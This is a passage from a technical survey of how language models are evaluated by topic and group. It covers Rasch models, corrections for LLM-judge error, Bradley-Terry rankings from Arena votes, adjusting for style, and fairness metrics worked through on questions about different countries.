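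The overall score hides much of this variation because it averages seven qualities, most of which nearly every model has. The lowest overall score was 81.2, but the lowest combined score on the two qualities that deal directly with risk was 52.4. One configuration of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked 91st overall and 41st on risk. The best configurations scored above 95 on both measures, so a model can show sympathy and also ask careful questions.

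### Separating hard criteria from poor answers

Low marks can mean that the answer was poor, that the criterion was hard to meet, or that the grader was strict. Researchers in educational testing separate these with a Rasch model, which places them all on one scale. Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, applied one to CodeHelp, a tutor that helps students find mistakes in their programs without giving away the solution. Two experts each marked 249 exchanges from a university course on five criteria. The model is:

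ln(p / (1 − p)) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the grader + effect of the context

Here p is the chance that the grader marks the criterion as met. If we leave out the context, an answer of quality 1 judged by a grader of average severity has a 38% chance of meeting a criterion of difficulty 1.5, where the right side is −0.5. The chance rises to 92% for a criterion of difficulty −1.5, where the right side is 2.5. The answer is the same in both cases, so the difference in raw marks would reflect the difficulty of the criteria.

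The method is most useful when different graders mark different topics. If a strict expert marks all the questions about memory errors and a lenient one marks all the questions about loops, the tutor will seem worse at memory errors. As long as the two experts also mark some of the same answers, the model can estimate how strict each one is and remove the difference. In this study the experts were almost equally strict, so the correction changed little.

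The context term covers the topic of the question and whether the student gave enough information. Giving enough information seemed to raise the chance of meeting each criterion by 4 to 8 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranges included zero because only 5% of exchanges lacked it. Adding topics made the model's predictions slightly worse. All the students were working on the same assignment, and one topic label applied to 239 of the 249 exchanges, so the model had little variation in topic to learn from.

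Shin and colleagues conclude that finding the student's mistake was harder for the tutor than offering guidance. Their model estimates the tutor's chance of success at about 18% for identifying or locating a mistake and 50% for guidance. The raw marks have the opposite order, with the experts giving credit for identifying and locating mistakes in about half of the exchanges and for guidance in only 40%. The two orders should agree, because both experts marked every exchange on every criterion. The 18% is for a student who gave too little information, but adjusting for that raises it only to about 22%, so the raw marks are the safer guide here.

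The study also covers only one tutor, CodeHelp. If CodeHelp gives poor answers about a topic, readers can't tell from the data whether the topic is hard for every tutor or only for this one. Researchers would need to put the same questions to several tutors to find out.

### Gaps made by the judge

Most large breakdowns rely on LLM judges, and a judge can be better at grading one topic than another. Suppose a model gives helpful answers 80% of the time on both cooking and immigration. The judge recognises 95% of the helpful answers on cooking but only 80% on immigration. On both topics it wrongly passes 10% of the unhelpful ones. The measured scores are:

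cooking: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%

immigration: 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 10% = 66%

The judge has created a gap of 12 points between two topics on which the model is equally helpful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for medical screening tests:

true score = (measured score − false pass rate) / (recognition rate − false pass rate)

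The recognition rate is the share of helpful answers that the judge passes, and the false pass rate is the share of unhelpful ones that it passes. Evaluators estimate both by having people grade a sample of the same answers. The formula gives (78 − 10) / (95 − 10) = 80% for cooking and (66 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 80% for immigration, so the estimated share of helpful answers is the same for both topics.

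The correction has to use separate rates for each topic. If an evaluator pooled the two samples and used the average recognition rate, 87.5%, for both topics, the corrected scores would be 88% for cooking and 72% for immigration, and the false gap would grow from 12 points to more than 15.

A judge's errors can also make real gaps between topics look smaller. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a model's true scores are 90% on one topic and 40% on another, this judge will score it at 84% and 54%, reducing the gap from 50 points to 30.

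Differences between subjects can be much larger than in the cooking example. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two open models judge answers to difficult exam questions with known answers. The table gives the rates for one judge, Gemma 4 31B, on answers by a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column applies those rates to an imaginary model that is right 80% of the time in every subject.

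| Subject | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers passed | Measured score if the true score is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 98% | 45% | 87% |
| Maths | 92% | 25% | 78% |
| Law | 85% | 36% | 75% |
| Engineering | 51% | 9% | 43% |

A reader of the last column would conclude that the model was twice as good at biology as at engineering. Part of the judge's error may come from a difference in standards. Fiedler hid the final answer and asked the judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A right answer reached by weak reasoning would be correct according to the answer key, but the judge could reasonably fail it. Stronger judges may also do better.

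A judge's error rates can also differ between models on the same topic. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the other judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points below Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, Gemma 3's score fell to 33 points below Qwen's.

In mental health, the evidence on judges is more encouraging. Vowels and colleagues found that GPT-4o, used as a judge, matched the clinicians' agreed verdict on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. They conclude that the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did. But an agreed verdict is easier to match than one person's opinion, because individual errors tend to cancel out. If every item were a yes-or-no question and clinicians erred independently, two clinicians who each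 matched the agreed verdict 94.4% of the time would match each other on 0.944² + 0.056² = 89.4% of items. Under those assumptions, the judge was about as reliable as one clinician.

The judge's reliability also varied by topic. On risk exploration, it matched the clinicians on 88.1% of items about self-harm and 81.8% of items about domestic violence. Domestic violence also had the lowest average score of the four risks, 88.9 against 92.3 for self-harm. The judge's errors may explain some of the 3.4-point difference, but agreement rates don't show whether those errors were too harsh or too lenient.

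Measuring a judge's errors topic by topic takes a lot of human grading. In the cooking and immigration example, suppose people grade 200 answers on each topic and the judge grades an unlimited number. Lee and colleagues' formula would give the corrected score a margin of error of about 4 points for cooking and 8 for immigration. Averaging the 200 human grades alone would give a margin of 5.5 points for both, so using the judge makes the estimate more precise on cooking but less precise on immigration. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none gave a more precise result than the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

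Fiedler recommends PPI++, a method that combines human grades with the judge's and relies less on the judge where it is weak. It needs human grades for each model being compared. In biology, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

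## Ranking models topic by topic from human votes

An evaluator can let the people who ask the questions pick the better answers, instead of writing a rubric or using an LLM judge. The best-known site for this is Arena, which was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls it a tie, or marks both as bad. A vote for one answer over the other is called a pairwise preference.

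### From votes to scores

Counting wins is a poor way to rank models that face different opponents. A model that wins 60% of its votes against weak models may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong models. Arena and similar sites therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

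chance that model 1 beats model 2 = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂)

If model 1 has a strength of 1.1 and model 2 has a strength of 0, then e^θ is 3 for model 1 and 1 for model 2, and model 1 should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the votes. If model 2 beats model 3 in two votes out of three, model 3 must have a strength of about −0.69, for which e^θ is 0.5. The formula then predicts that model 1 would beat model 3 in 3/(3 + 0.5) = 86% of votes, even if nobody has ever compared them. The prediction only works if the results fit on a single scale. If model 3 usually beat model 1, for example, no set of strengths could reproduce all three results.

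A program finds the model strengths that best predict all the votes together. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting site for questions about scientific literature, uses this method instead of chess-style Elo ratings. Elo ratings change after every vote, so the order of the votes can affect the result. The site counts every vote twice, so that a tie can give each model one win.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale like the one used in chess. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a conversion in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 25-point lead means 54%.

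Only the differences between scores within a table are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A model could therefore lead the table for immigration questions while giving answers that no immigration lawyer would accept. The tables for different topics also have separate zero points, so a score of 1,450 in coding and 1,400 in immigration does not mean that a model is worse at immigration.

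### A separate table for each topic

The simplest way to rank models on a topic is to apply the same method to the votes on that topic alone. Arena does this for its category tables. A message can have several category tags or none, so one vote may count in several tables.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a growing number of categories. In November 2025, Arena added tables for eight occupational fields, including law and government, and medicine and healthcare. It also added an Expert table for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. In February 2026, it split web development into single-page sites and larger applications, and in May it added more web categories after analysing over 250,000 prompts.

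The definition of a category affects the ranking. In October 2025 Arena changed its Coding category to exclude prompts that resembled code but had nothing to do with coding. It applied the new rule to old votes as well, so a model's rank in Coding could change without any new votes.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much model rankings differ between topics. The researchers analysed 135,634 votes that Arena collected on 53 models between April and July 2025. GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of each prompt, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 400 narrow categories. GPT-5.2 then grouped these into 53 broader categories and 8 top-level ones, and the researchers corrected the result by hand.

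About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, a far larger share than in OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT. The overall table therefore gives a lot of weight to programmers' preferences.

For each of the 53 broader categories, the researchers ranked the models by their share of wins, leaving out ties. They compared each ranking with the overall ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

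| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front ends | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

The overall table works nearly as well as a topic-specific one for choosing a model to answer home repair questions, but it could badly mislead someone who needs to process data. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, yet three ranked in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used a language model to suggest reasons for these votes, and correctness and precision in handling structured data came up repeatedly.

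Some of the spread in correlations is probably noise, because rankings are less certain in categories with fewer votes. A model's share of wins also depends on which opponents it faced, which a Bradley-Terry score would have corrected for. But chance is unlikely to explain why three models from one company rose so far together. The Chinese model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. That difference is also too large to be due to chance, even among the roughly 2,800 combinations of model and category.

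Jung and colleagues also built an interface that lets readers make their own ranking. A reader picks the categories that matter to them and gives some double weight, and the interface reorders the models. Clicking a score shows the prompts it is based on.

Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI models tried the interface in 45-minute interviews. One who had thought Claude Opus was the best model found that Gemini Pro was ahead in the categories they had chosen. Another saw that a Kimi model had won all its votes in a category about maths education, but ignored this because there were so few votes. A third found that some broad categories looked relevant but contained narrower ones unrelated to their work. The interviews show that people can use such a tool sensibly, but the study did not check whether they ended up with better models.

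### Letting a model's strength depend on the prompt

Splitting the votes into separate tables is wasteful, because a table for legal questions ignores everything that the other votes reveal about the same models. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, instead fit one formula to all the votes and let each model's strength vary with the prompt:

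θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + x·βᵢ

Here x lists the prompt's features as numbers, such as 1 if the prompt involves code and 0 if it doesn't. β₀ᵢ is the strength of model i when every feature is zero, and βᵢ lists how much each feature adds to or subtracts from that strength. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the strengths into chances of winning, as before. An example with two imaginary models and one feature shows how the leader can change with the prompt.

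| | Prompt without code (x = 0) | Prompt with code (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of model A | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Strength of model B | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Chance that A wins | 55% | 31% |

To find out how certain a rank is, the researchers compute an interval for the difference in strength between each pair of models on a given kind of prompt. If the interval for A's strength minus B's lies entirely above zero, A is clearly better. If it includes zero, the votes don't show which is better. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly worse. Among ten models, one with two clearly better and three clearly worse could be anywhere from third to seventh.

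Checking whether the two models' own intervals overlap is less reliable. Suppose A's strength is 0.50 and B's is 0.20, each with a margin of error of 0.20. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.28. The difference is 0.30, so the data support ranking A above B even though their intervals overlap between 0.30 and 0.40. The researchers also widen the intervals to allow for the number of pairs they compare at once.

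Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to ten models, using the same set of Arena votes as Jung and colleagues and the ten tags that come with it. The table gives the ranks of five of the models on prompts with a single tag. The brackets show the range of possible ranks at 95% confidence.

| Model | Code | Maths | Creativity | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 4 (2–9) | 2 (1–8) |
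| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 4 (1–7) | 7 (2–9) | 4 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–2) | 9 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (1–10) |

Most of the ranges are wide. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked fourth on maths, but it could have been anywhere from first to seventh. The votes mostly separated a few strong models from a few weak ones, so the ranks alone make the order of all ten models look more certain than it is.

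The clearest differences appeared when the researchers combined tags to represent realistic prompts. Grok-4 ranked first on creative prompts and last on complex coding, and each 95% confidence interval included only that rank. Qwen-Max showed nearly the opposite pattern, ranking second on complex coding (interval 1–3) and ninth on creative prompts (4–10).

Grok-4 ranked fifth of the ten models on the code tag alone, so its rank on the complex coding mix doesn't show that it was the worst at code. The mix has five more tags, including problem solving and real-world tasks, and Grok-4 ranked ninth on both of those. The formula adds up the effects of the six tags and assumes that each effect stays the same whichever other tags are present. If Grok-4 handled real-world coding well but other real-world tasks badly, the formula would miss that difference. These ranks are also out of date, because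 Arena added Grok 4.7 to its tables in September 2026.

A feature can be a quantity as well as a tag. In a test with five older models and prompt length as the only feature, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first on prompts shorter than 240 tokens (words or pieces of words). The rankings became less certain as prompts got longer, and beyond 1,127 tokens any of the five models could have held any rank. In the formula, a model's strength also changes at a constant rate with prompt length, so a model that gains on the others between 100 and 200 tokens is predicted to keep gaining at the same rate at 2,000.

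### A ranking for a single prompt

Tags are crude, because "code" covers both a beginner's first program and a fault in a bank's payment system. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces tags with a language model that reads the whole prompt. It outputs a Bradley-Terry strength for every chat model, which gives a ranking for that one prompt.

The researchers trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. For each vote, the system read the prompt and estimated a strength for each model, and training adjusted the system so that the Bradley-Terry formula predicted the actual winner more accurately. It never reads the answers, so it can forecast which model will do best before any has replied.

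Such a system is most useful for narrow topics. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts involve SQL, a language for querying databases, and Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking of models on SQL needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. To get that many, the whole site would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes. A ranking for one kind of SQL query would require even more.

The researchers tested the forecasts on 41,507 held-out votes. The overall table predicted these votes somewhat better than random guessing, and the best version of the new system beat the table by several times that margin.

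They also built a router, which sends each prompt to whichever of 34 models has the highest predicted strength, and entered it on Arena as a single model. In January 2025 it took first place with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best individual model, which is equivalent to winning about 54% of direct comparisons. On the worst-group score, which measures each competitor in its weakest category, the lead grew to 51 points, or about 57% of comparisons. A router can avoid a model's weak topics by sending those prompts to other models. Two larger versions of the router scored lower, which the researchers attributed to statistical variation, so the winning version's true lead may be smaller than 25 points.

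A company can also give the system a sample of its customers' prompts and combine the forecasts into one table. In tests on Chinese-language and maths prompts, the result became stable after 100 to 250 prompts. These prompts don't need votes, because the system forecasts from the 1.5 million votes it was trained on. If a topic is rare in those votes, the system has to extrapolate from other prompts, and its forecast may be wrong.

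Bradley-Terry scores only show how models compare with each other. One version of the system partly solves this by using the votes that mark both answers as bad. In effect, it compares every model with an imaginary bad one whose strength is fixed at zero, so a low score suggests that a model's answers are poor in themselves as well as worse than its rivals'.

Arena released its own router, Max, in February 2026. It draws on more than 5 million votes and sends each prompt to the model it predicts will handle it best.

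### Who casts the votes

A topic table also depends on who votes. Arena's voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and the large share of programming prompts suggests that many are developers. For the HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues recruited voters to fill 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers work at Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for studies and supplied them for this one. Prolific would benefit if evaluators decided they needed such samples, although the team has published its data for others to check.

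These voters asked about different subjects than Arena's voters did. Health was the most common at 12.9%, followed by sport at 8.8% and technology at 8.1%. Only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical help. Each person sent the same messages to two models at once for at least three turns, then compared the models on four qualities and picked an overall winner.

The statistical model resembles the prompt-dependent formula, except that its features describe the voter. Each chat model has a general strength plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers then weight the groups to match the census.

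Rankings differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so differences in sample size probably don't explain why age stands out. The ranks exaggerate some differences, because many lower-placed models had nearly equal scores and a small change could move them several places.

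It would be useful to know whether older and younger people prefer different models on the same topic, but even on health, the most common topic, each age group would have only about 240 to 340 comparisons. The 28 models form 378 possible pairs, so there would be less than one vote per pair on average.

Only 10% of comparisons were ties when participants chose an overall winner, but 65% were ties when they judged trust, ethics and safety. The models may be equally trustworthy, or ordinary conversations may seldom test trustworthiness. For example, someone who asks two models about football learns little about how either would treat a person in danger. Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios designed to test these qualities.

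Voters' values matter most on disputed topics. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 Arena prompts about political or historical disputes. Of the 2,316 responses to them, 6% took a side and 1% were refusals. The rest presented several viewpoints or stayed neutral. Responses took sides most often on questions that asked for a value judgment, such as which country is right in a conflict.

In the 81 votes where only one response took a side and the voter picked a winner, the response that took a side won 54% of the time. The uncertainty range was 44% to 65%, so it is unclear whether voters like or dislike models that take sides. Jung and colleagues warn that the ranking on such topics could change if people with different views started voting. That is plausible, but they could not test it because Arena's votes don't include the voters' opinions.

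### Do votes reward style?

Critics of these rankings say that voters choose the answer that looks better. Maths is a good test of this because the answers are either right or wrong. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash check the responses to maths prompts with a definite answer, and kept the 2,143 votes on which the two models agreed. In 23% of these, exactly one response was correct, and voters chose it only 74% of the time. Some of the other 26% may have been ties. Mistakes were common on questions with complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts and taxes.

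Both responses were correct in another 67% of cases, and voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. They even picked one in 79% of votes on simple greetings such as "hi there". These votes measure something other than accuracy, but they aren't necessarily mistakes, since a clear explanation is a good reason to prefer one of two correct answers.

A small preference for one model's style can outweigh a large difference in accuracy. Suppose model A answers 90% of maths questions correctly and model B answers 70%, and their errors are independent. A alone is right on 27% of questions and B alone on 7%. On the other 66%, both are right or both are wrong. If voters pick the correct answer 74% of the time when only one is correct, and split evenly on the rest, A wins:

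0.27 × 74% + 0.07 × 26% + 0.66 × 50% = 55%

If voters prefer B's presentation on 60% of the remaining questions, A's share falls to 48%, and the less accurate model ranks first.

Defenders of voting reply that an evaluator can measure style and adjust for it by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ₁ − θ₂ + γ × (difference in style)

Here p is the chance that model 1 wins, and γ is the effect of a feature such as length or the amount of bold text. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* (2025) applied this kind of adjustment, called style control, when it compared 139 models on general and expert prompts. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct two other biases in votes cast during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company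 as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

The adjustment can change a model's win rate substantially. Suppose model 1 wins 60% of votes against model 2 and uses one standard deviation more bold text. Adjusting for the 30% effect from single exchanges on Compar:IA lowers model 1's odds of winning from 1.5 to 1.5/1.3 = 1.15, a win rate of 54%.

But the effect of style varies between kinds of conversation. The 7% effect from longer conversations on the same site would give an adjusted figure of 58%. An evaluator who used the 30% correction everywhere would underrate model 1 on topics that people discuss at length. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects in its search table than in ordinary chat, and it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry formula for search while it studied those effects. Evaluators should estimate the effect of style separately for each topic that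 has enough votes.

Preferences about style may also differ from prompt to prompt. Jung and colleagues examined maths prompts that both models answered correctly, and labelled 50% of the winning responses as concise and 48% as elaborate. A single correction for length can't account for voters who want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another.

Style can also be part of being helpful. Numbered steps make it easier to fill in a benefit form, and an answer may be longer because it covers an exception that applies to the user. If clear layout wins votes because it helps people, adjusting for it removes some of the helpfulness the evaluator wanted to measure. Evaluators can report the ranking both with and without the adjustment. If a model leads only without it, its advantage may come from presentation, and someone has to read the answers to see whether that presentation was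 useful.

Adjusting for style doesn't help voters notice a wrong answer, so topics with checkable facts need a separate measure of accuracy. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for the factual accuracy of responses as well as people's preferences. Jung and colleagues suggest letting readers choose a different measure for each topic, such as correctness for maths.

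## Fairness metrics, worked through on questions about different countries

A fairness metric compares one model's scores across groups of questions, such as those about richer and poorer countries. There are several ways to make this comparison, and they often rank models differently by fairness.

### Four metrics and the judgements behind them

Let b be a model's score for the group it serves best and w its score for the group it serves worst, both as shares of helpful answers. The four usual metrics are:

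gap = b − w

ratio = w / b

worst-group score = w

ratio of failure rates = (1 − w) / (1 − b)

Equal scores give a gap of 0 and make both ratios 1. Two imaginary models show how the metrics can conflict.

| | Best group | Worst group | Gap | Ratio | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Strong model | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.89 | 2.00 |

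The gaps are identical, but the strong model looks fairer by the ratio and less fair by the ratio of failure rates. The two ratios equal 1 − gap/b and 1 + gap/(1 − b), so when b rises and the gap stays the same, the first moves towards 1 and the second moves away from it. A developer whose models improve while the gap stays the same can therefore report growing fairness, and a critic can use the same scores to report growing unfairness.

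Each metric reflects a value judgement. The gap treats a percentage point as equally valuable anywhere on the scale, so it measures how many more people per hundred go without help. The ratio gives a 10-point loss more weight where help is already scarce. The ratio of failure rates suits services that people expect to work, such as advice on drug doses, where they would naturally complain that one group suffers twice as many mistakes. The worst-group score leaves out the best group, which makes sense if the first duty is to the people who get the least help.

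### A test of recipes, holidays and landmarks

Sun, Hou and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of comparison to dialogue models in *Are Akpans Trick or Treat*. They completed the paper in early 2023, so its results are dated, but it shows each step of the method.

The researchers collected the names of dishes, holidays and landmarks in 189 countries from Wikipedia. They sorted the countries into four levels of development using the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. They put each name into a template, such as "Can you tell me how to make ___?" They then cut each group to the size of the smallest, leaving 546 dishes, 38 holidays and 140 landmarks per level, or 2,896 questions in all.

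An answer counted as helpful only if it received all three labels: relevant and coherent, useful (it dealt with the request or moved it forward), and informative (it gave specific details). Paid workers labelled 1,192 answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and 254 exchanges between people. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier, a small language model that predicts the labels, on part of this data and used it to label the test answers. Two of the researchers also labelled ChatGPT's answers by hand.

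The classifier was better at some scenarios than others. The table gives its F1 score, which falls when it passes unhelpful answers or rejects helpful ones. A perfect score is 100.

| Answers by | Recipes | Holidays | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 67 | 79 | 86 |
| BlenderBot | 84 | 60 | 53 |
| ChatGPT | 98 | 84 | 97 |

F1 tends to be higher when most answers are helpful, as ChatGPT's answers about recipes were, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the classifier was clearly unreliable on BlenderBot's answers about holidays and landmarks. It also rated 71 of ChatGPT's 152 answers about holidays as helpful, while the researchers rated only 51 as helpful.

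### The recipe results under each metric

The table gives the percentage of helpful answers about recipes at each level of development, followed by the metrics. The brackets show who or what marked the answers.

| | Very high | High | Medium | Low | Gap | Ratio | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (classifier) | 20.15 | 21.10 | 18.71 | 12.35 | 8.75 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| BlenderBot (classifier) | 65.70 | 67.53 | 65.29 | 65.93 | 2.24 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
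| ChatGPT (people) | 84.26 | 86.17 | 83.63 | 76.20 | 9.97 | 0.88 | 1.72 |
| ChatGPT (classifier) | 84.33 | 87.79 | 84.89 | 79.82 | 7.97 | 0.91 | 1.65 |

According to the human labels for ChatGPT, its gap was 9.97 points, up from 8.75 with GPT-3, while the ratio improved from 0.59 to 0.88. ChatGPT still failed 1.7 times as often on dishes from the least developed countries as on those from the best-served group. The worst-group score rose from 12% to 76%, far more than any other metric changed.

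However, the gap grew only when the graders differed, with the classifier marking GPT-3 and people marking ChatGPT. When the classifier marked both, the gap shrank from 8.75 points to 7.97. The classifier overrated ChatGPT's answers for the least developed countries, where ChatGPT did worst, by 3.6 points, but overrated those for the most developed by only 0.1. As a result, its scores understated the gap that people found by a fifth.

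The metrics also disagree about which of ChatGPT's scenarios was the least fair. These figures use the human labels.

| | Best group | Worst group | Gap | Ratio | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 86.2% | 76.2% | 10.0 points | 0.88 | 1.72 |
| Holidays | 44.7% | 26.3% | 18.4 points | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| Landmarks | 74.3% | 69.3% | 5.0 points | 0.93 | 1.19 |

Holidays have the largest gap between groups, although 38 questions per group may be too few to trust it. Recipes have a larger ratio of failure rates than holidays, because ChatGPT failed on most holiday questions even for the best group. For landmarks, ChatGPT did best on countries with a medium level of development, so helpfulness did not rise steadily with wealth.

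### Equal scores or a guaranteed minimum

BlenderBot had almost no gap on recipes, and it was the fairest of the three models by the gap and both ratios. But ChatGPT was helpful more often for its worst group (76%) than BlenderBot was for its best (68%). If the labels are right, choosing BlenderBot because it has the smallest gap would give every group helpful answers less often than choosing ChatGPT.

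A developer could shrink ChatGPT's gap by having it refuse some questions about French and German food, but that would help nobody in Benin. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It is a reason to set a minimum score for every group. If an evaluator set that minimum at 80%, ChatGPT would miss it by about 4 points for the least developed countries.

Requiring a minimum score for every group also has weaknesses. If the minimum is 80%, a model that scores 81% for one group and 99% for another would pass, even though it fails the first group 19 times as often. The evaluator also has to justify choosing 80%, perhaps by checking how often an ordinary web search answers the same questions.

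Equal scores matter most when people are competing. If two students use a chatbot to apply for the same scholarship, better help for one reduces the other's chances, even if both get good help. A good recipe for one person takes nothing away from anyone else, so for recipes the worst-group score seems the better test of fairness, and the gap between groups is more useful as a clue that the model could do better.

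### What else could produce the gap

Sun and colleagues warn that unhelpful answers could discourage marginalised groups from using these systems. In their test, the models did worse on questions about some countries' dishes, which could have several causes.

One explanation is scarce source material. Wikipedia supplied an average of 62 dishes for each country at the highest level of development and 10 for each at the lowest. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review how scarcity affects training. Each appearance of a fact adjusts the model slightly, so a rare fact produces few adjustments, and later text can overwrite them. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) similarly found that models predicted public opinion more accurately for countries with more internet use and higher incomes.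 Internet use accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, so scarce data is probably only part of the explanation.

The items may also differ in how obscure they are. One of the paper's examples contrasts Labor Day in Spain, which ChatGPT described well, with Concord Day in Niger, which it did not recognise. Many countries celebrate Labor Day. The question about it also named Spain, while the question about Concord Day didn't mention Niger. An evaluator could match items by how often people view their Wikipedia pages, but this would also hide some of the unfairness, since a Nigerien holiday may get few views because few people in Niger are online.

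A country's dishes are also a poor stand-in for its people. The study lists home fries under Germany, although most cooks would call them American, and someone in Berlin may ask about akpan, the Beninese dessert in the paper's title. All the questions were in English and none described the user, so the test can't show whether a model treats Beninese users worse. Testing that would require varying the user and keeping the question the same.

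Finally, Sun and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true. GPT-3 and ChatGPT both earned a helpful label for describing a radio transmitter in Luxembourg, but GPT-3 put its frequency at about 235 kHz and ChatGPT at 153 kHz. ChatGPT's admission that it had no information about a monument counted as a failure. A model that invents a plausible recipe for every dish would have no fairness gap. BlenderBot, which described a Japanese shrine as a series of novels, may have come close to this.

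*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' predictions with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted how people in 90 societies would rate 150 situations, such as laughing at a funeral. Their errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations between error and development of −0.52 to −0.77.

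Most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its survey ratings varied across situations. The models also predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. A model that guesses close to the average will do badly on any unusual society, rich or poor, and less developed societies tended to be more unusual in this survey. The adjustment helps explain the errors, but people in those societies still get worse predictions.

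### Everyday knowledge in 2025 and 2026

Newer models answer far more questions correctly, but their accuracy still differs widely between countries. BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark, has questions about daily life, such as the most common snack for schoolchildren, with answers from local people. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD and tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. On the original questions, all asked in English, the size of the gap between countries depends on the question format.

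| GPT-4.1 | United States | Ethiopia | Gap | Ratio | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 80.2% | 42.2% | 38.0 points | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| Multiple choice | 95.2% | 77.2% | 18.1 points | 0.81 | 4.8 |

Multiple choice halves the gap but raises the ratio of failure rates, because GPT-4.1 makes very few mistakes about the United States when given the options. Multiple-choice scores can also overstate a model's knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that accuracy fell significantly for four models when the researchers shuffled the options.

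The original questions have been public since 2024, and some teams' systems scored 100% on China, so Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that newer models have trained on them. On the new questions, again in English, GPT-4.1 scored from 43.4% on Morocco to 85.2% on Singapore. A system that used the newer GPT-5.2 and could look up cultural information narrowed the gap from 42 points to 34. Countries' wealth does not explain the scores well, since GPT-4.1 scored lower on Japan (54%) and Sweden (59%) than on Ecuador and the Philippines (both 61%).

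Asking in a local language helped in some places and hurt in others.

| GPT-4.1, short answers | In English | In a local language |
|---|---|---|
| France | 67.4% | 78.6% (French) |
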